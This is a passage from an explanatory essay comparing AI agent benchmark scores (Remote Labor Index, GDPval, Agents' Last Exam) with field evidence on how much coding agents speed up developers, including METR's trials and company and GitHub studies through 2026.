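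A low acceptance rate also raises the cost of each accepted project. If Claude Fable 5 reached its $150 spending limit on every project, each accepted one would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a professional's work. The actual cost must be lower, because many projects would not have reached the limit, and it would be lower still for a client who knew which projects the agent could do. Without that knowledge, a client would also have to find the faults in five out of six deliveries.

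### Long projects and hard projects

METR's time horizons are based on the finding that agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety tested for this pattern in freelance work and found that agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the professional's hours increased. Agents still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but they need only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

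This evidence is limited because evaluators accepted only 15 of GPT-5.5's projects, so there can't be many successes in each range of hours. Differences between fields such as music and coding could also hide a decline in success on longer projects within each field. A freelance programmer might well find that agents do worse on longer jobs, as METR did with software. But a client can't use hours alone to guess whether an agent will succeed at a project.

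### GDPval

Agents appear far more capable on OpenAI's benchmark GDPval. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy and take an expert seven hours on average, according to *GDPval* (2025). In one, a sales manager for medical equipment has to prepare a quotation for a possible client. In another, a government employee has to answer an inquiry about a savings plan.

Experts wrote the tasks, and professionals produced a reference answer for each. *GDPval Benchmark Design* explains that a grader from the same occupation compares the agent's output with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. The agent's combined share of wins and ties is the score that best matches the automation rate.

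When GDPval came out, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%, according to the blog post *GDPVAL* (2025). By February 2026, Brand and Burnham put the best score at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not report a GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra in October, according to EconoTimes (2026).

### Why the two scores differ so much

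GPT-5.5 matched or beat a professional on 85% of GDPval tasks, but evaluators accepted its work on 6% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of this gap probably exists because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval's tasks as mostly research and writing, which agents deliver as text, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index consists mainly of visual work such as video, product design and architecture, and current models are weaker with images than with text.

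Leaving content writing out of the index widens the gap. If a fifth of the projects had been writing, and GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 85% of those and 6.25% of the rest, its automation rate would have been 22%. The 6.25% is therefore a poor estimate of how much freelance work GPT-5.5 could do, though it may be a good estimate for the types of project the index includes.

It is less clear whether the size of the projects matters. They take four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, yet agents did no worse on the longer projects within the index. The number of parts may explain more than the number of hours. A GDPval task might call for one email, whereas a freelance project can require dozens of files that must be consistent with one another. In October 2025, 15% of the agents' deliveries had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next.

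Both benchmarks give the agent nearly all the context it needs, so context can't explain much of the gap. This is realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's business beyond the brief. But office workers have to gather information from colleagues, old files and company policies. This is one reason a high GDPval score doesn't show that an agent can do an office job. In Epoch AI's in-house tests, where agents had to find the relevant information themselves, Hong found that no model met the standard for an employee.

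### A bathroom that wins the vote

Graders in GDPval say which output they prefer, while those in the Remote Labor Index also decide whether a client would accept the work. Graders can prefer an output that a client would still reject.

In the apartment project, for example, the client wants three designs for a bathroom, with at least three pictures of each, and six furniture layouts. The client also wants 3D models, as well as plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floors and toilet installation. The agent has to deliver about 30 files in all. The professional took 22 hours. GPT-5.5's delivery, described earlier, included an attractive picture from an image generator and a misshapen 3D model.

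Suppose three designers compare GPT-5.5's picture with a professional's, without knowing who made either. Two find GPT-5.5's bathroom more attractive, so it gets full credit. The designers then open the other files on the client's behalf and find that the 3D model doesn't match the picture, so the client can't use it to adjust the design or see how the room will fit together. All three reject the work, so it now gets no credit.

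This vote is hypothetical, and a real GDPval grader would probably look beyond one picture, because graders consider accuracy and completeness, among other qualities. A designer who examined every file would be unlikely to prefer a package with a broken 3D model. How much preference and acceptance differ therefore depends on how thoroughly people check the work. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how either benchmark gets its graders to think like a paying customer instead of judging by appearances.

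The Remote Labor Index also uses the professional's work as its yardstick, so the wording of the question probably explains only a small part of the 79-point gap. A comparison between two agents is different, because both can be unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators make such comparisons and turned the results into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If two agents have scores of A and B, the chance that evaluators prefer the first is

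1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

In October 2025, Manus had an Elo score of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, so evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. But they accepted only 2.5% of Manus's work and 0.8% of Gemini's. The difference in Elo is useful for tracking progress, but a client would have had little reason to hire either agent.

### Grading professional work with code

Human grading is slow, and the Center's automated judge scored newer models much too high. According to Note's *Surprise upset*, Agents' Last Exam instead uses fixed programs for more than 90% of its grading. The tasks come from the past work of professionals in 55 fields, including 3D modelling and data analysis. The agent works on a virtual computer, through both a command line and a graphical interface.

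GPT-5.5 had the highest score on Agents' Last Exam soon after the benchmark's release, with a pass rate of 24.0%. It beat Claude Fable 5, although Fable completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5 in the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, now has the best result on the exam, according to OpenAI's announcement.

Grading by code can catch errors that a hurried person would miss. A program could measure the walls in GPT-5.5's 3D model and check them against the floor plan, however good the picture looks. It would be much harder to write a program that rejects a ring because its prongs look cheap. Grading by code is therefore likely to work better for a spreadsheet or an engineering part than for an advertisement.

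### Is the Remote Labor Index fair to agents?

Acceptance is partly a matter of taste, and the evaluators aren't the clients who commissioned the work. This mattered little in 2025, because failures such as empty files left little room for disagreement, but it matters more as the work improves. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often in future and suggest using more experienced people and giving them more time. Evaluators already found it harder to choose between two agents. Given three options, including a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, though they rarely picked opposite winners.

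A more serious problem is the lack of a human baseline. The professional's delivery counts as acceptable by definition, so nobody knows how often evaluators would accept the work of a second freelancer with the same brief. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. If evaluators accepted 70% of a second freelancer's work, Claude Fable 5's rate would be nearly a quarter of the human rate instead of about a sixth. The gap would still be large, so the missing baseline mainly makes its size uncertain.

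The index can also be fairly criticised for its heavy share of multimedia work. Mazeika and colleagues reply that earlier benchmarks concentrated on software and writing, while the freelance market is much more varied. Their index fills a gap in what benchmarks measure, but it covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and Brand and Burnham say that there is far more remote labour than it represents. The agents also work on Linux computers, which can't run standard programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, so some of their failures may come from having to use less capable substitutes. The 15.8% figure therefore isn't an estimate of the share of all remote work that an agent can do.

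Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for selecting fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They argue that many tasks don't justify the price of a leading model. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. This selection suits tracking the most advanced models, but it doesn't help a client who needs an animated advertisement.

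Finally, an agent working alone may do much worse than a person working with one. Agents in the Remote Labor Index can't ask the client questions or respond to the client's comments, whereas a jeweller could take Claude Fable 5's ring and redesign the prongs. Mazeika and colleagues aimed to measure full automation, and they see GDPval's results as a sign that AI could do a great deal to assist professionals. The automation rate is the relevant figure for a client who wants to replace the freelancer. A freelancer considering an agent needs to know how many hours it would save, which neither benchmark measures. If evaluators rejected two apartment designs, both would count as the same failure, even if a professional could fix one in ten minutes and the other would take longer to repair than to redo.

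## Do rising scores show up in the output of people who use agents?

Pass rates don't include the time people spend instructing an agent, checking its work and fixing its mistakes, so researchers have to study people who use agents at work to find out how many hours the agents save.

The earlier break-even formula applies when a person redoes every task that the agent fails. Often they can repair the agent's work instead. If they spend w minutes on instructions, c minutes checking the result, and another r minutes repairing it when it isn't acceptable, the expected time is

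w + c + (1 − p)r

where p is the agent's success rate. Here are three examples for a one-hour task that needs five minutes of instructions:

| Success rate | Checking | Repair | Expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 min | 20 min | 25 min | 35 min |
| 80% | 30 min | 60 min | 47 min | 13 min |
| 80% | 45 min | 60 min | 62 min | −2 min |

The agent that fails half the time saves the most time, because its work is quick to check and repair. In the second example, raising the success rate from 80% to 90% would improve the benchmark score and save another six minutes, while halving the checking time would save 15 minutes without changing the score.

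The person could also skip the check. In the second example, one result in five would then contain a mistake that nobody catches. Skipping the check saves time only if sorting out such a mistake later takes less than three and a half hours on average.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known measurement of time saved found no savings. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers chose the tasks, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

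Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Because chance decided which tasks allowed AI, the slowdown can't be the result of developers saving AI for their hardest tasks. It also fits METR's finding that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted some of the same issues alone, none of the patches METR reviewed was ready to merge. But the trial covered only 16 people, all working on code they knew very well. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), which reports an earlier trial at Google, estimated that AI made 96 engineers about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. Those engineers all did the same task, set by the researchers.

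The developers' choice of tasks may also have affected METR's result. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended work, where AI might have helped more.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect, and the researchers consider the data unreliable.

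The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

This kind of selection can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI cuts the time by 10% on half of them and by 60% on the other half, for an average of 35%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with the 60% saving from the trial, the measured saving will be only about 27%.

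METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some abandoned tasks when they weren't allowed to use it, and one completed none of those tasks. Others ran agents in the background while doing something else, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals suggest that developers valued the tools, although the 2025 participants also thought AI was saving them time when it wasn't.

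METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by comparing two models, so nobody has to work without AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

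This is direct evidence that a model with higher scores can make its users faster. (Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index accepted nearly four times as many of Fable 5's projects, though its working conditions there were also better.) But the pilot used only one task, which suits agents because they can time the program after each change to see whether it has improved. The result may not carry over to work that is harder to judge.

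METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

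Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the 2025 participants had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records don't rely on people's impressions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

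To estimate how much of the increase in output came from AI, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied its users' output by about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, so it could have come from AI (such as automatic code review) or from something else. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1 in total.

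However, AI use was not randomly assigned, and the estimate depends on the method. Two other methods, designed for cases where people adopt a tool at different times, give average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. According to the paper, these methods understate a benefit that grows as people use AI more. Heavy users' output roughly tripled while light users gained nothing, but this may be partly because productive developers have more use for AI.

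The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces, as they could when a company makes pull requests a target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes increased even faster than new features, but the data don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

The growth put a lot of pressure on reviewers. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5 times.

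| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes ("reverts") did not rise, so a sudden drop in quality is unlikely. But developers revert a change only if they notice a problem and decide to undo the change entirely instead of fixing it, so reverts are a poor measure of slower damage. In open-source projects, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026) found more churn in code written by agents than in code written by people, meaning that more of it was later changed or deleted. The company had in effect reduced c in the break-even formula, and its records can't show how much harm the mistakes it missed will do.

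The study also tested whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found no significant extra gain after any of them. This is only weak evidence that better models didn't help, because just 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the test misses any improvement that reached everyone.

### From lines of code to releases

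Developers still have to turn merged pull requests into a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers to trace the effect of AI through to releases, the numbered versions of a program that developers publish. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people would have been using such tools privately.

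The table shows the average increase in each developer's activity 21 to 30 weeks after they adopted a tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents work under the developer's supervision, and autonomous agents work alone and submit pull requests. A commit is a saved set of changes.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
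| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 31% |

Demirer and colleagues round the totals for commits and releases to 180% and 30%. The two figures cover slightly different tools, because autonomous agents can't publish releases and so contribute only to the commit figure. Without those agents, the commit figure is 145%, still much higher than the 30% for releases.

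Each figure averages individual developers' percentage changes, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. The 180% figure for commits is therefore not the increase in developers' combined output. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by only 62% among the most active quarter. The release figure comes from a much smaller group because it excludes anyone who published no releases in the weeks before adopting the tool.

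People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. The researchers therefore applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that commits rose by 23% in the long run. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, but it gives an idea of how large the bias from timing could be. A bias of that size is far too small to explain the results for agents.

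Counting releases also has a weakness, because a release can contain any amount of work. If a team that publishes a new version every month starts putting twice as many improvements into each one, the count stays the same.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used a measure closer to finished work, counting the "issues", or pieces of planned work, that 718 firms completed and put into use. After firms adopted coding agents, developers produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of completed issues did not rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%, though not a smaller one. The issues did not seem to have become larger either. These figures include employees who rarely used the agents, which helps explain why the coding gains are smaller than those on GitHub.

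People also don't necessarily use more software when more is produced. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps together still received about the same number of ratings in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to discover and try new apps.

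### Why is the gap so large?

One explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release what agents write. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

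Under this formula, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 43% and the following stage's by 25%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. The researchers chose the formula's values, 0.75 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (which gives the power of −3), to fit their results for autocomplete. So the formula describes how the gains shrink, but it doesn't prove that human effort is the cause.

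Reviews provide more direct evidence. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size.

Another explanation is that agents have improved mostly at the parts of a job that a program can check, so more of their output needs further work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked this way and on open-ended ones. When they tested leading agents, expert reviewers rejected the research papers the agents had written. The maintainers in METR's study also rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

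If this were the main cause of slow reviews, reviewers should be sending more work back. Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes did need revision. He et al. found that AI-written pull requests attracted slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of review, which suggests a shortage of reviewers' time instead. Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that differ between companies.

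Slow adoption can explain why AI has had little effect on firms or the economy as a whole, but not why people who already use agents write so much more code than they release. It might still play a part if their colleagues and procedures haven't adapted. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, and by more as they used it longer. The gain was 44% in newer code repositories and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which fits the disappointing result of METR's trial on mature projects.

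### Will better models remove the bottlenecks?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the limits as fixed. They want to know, for instance, how clinical trials could become quicker if AI finds promising drugs faster than researchers can test them. For a software company, the equivalent would be deciding which changes need a human reviewer.

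Others expect AI to take over the work that currently causes delays. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. Theahura adds that companies can record people doing the tasks AI still can't do and train models on the recordings. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the limit on output disappears if AI needs no human help at any stage, which supports part of this argument. They note that newer tools already help with later stages than autocomplete did and think the gap may narrow.

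There are signs of this in the field data. The company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its reviewing to AI and kept merging most of its pull requests. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among early Claude Code users rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and they attribute the rise mainly to the better model. By contrast, He and colleagues found that gains grew with experience. Neither study can fully separate the two effects, because developers gained experience as the models improved.

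Releases have not yet started catching up with commits, however. The percentage increase in releases was 28% as large as the increase in commits with autocomplete and 19% as large with interactive agents, though the margins of error are wide enough that the true shares could be equal. If better models were removing the bottlenecks between commit and release, this share should rise.

All three large studies end in spring 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether that has started to happen. AI companies have newer evidence, but little of it is public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations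 remain unsure how to interpret much of it.
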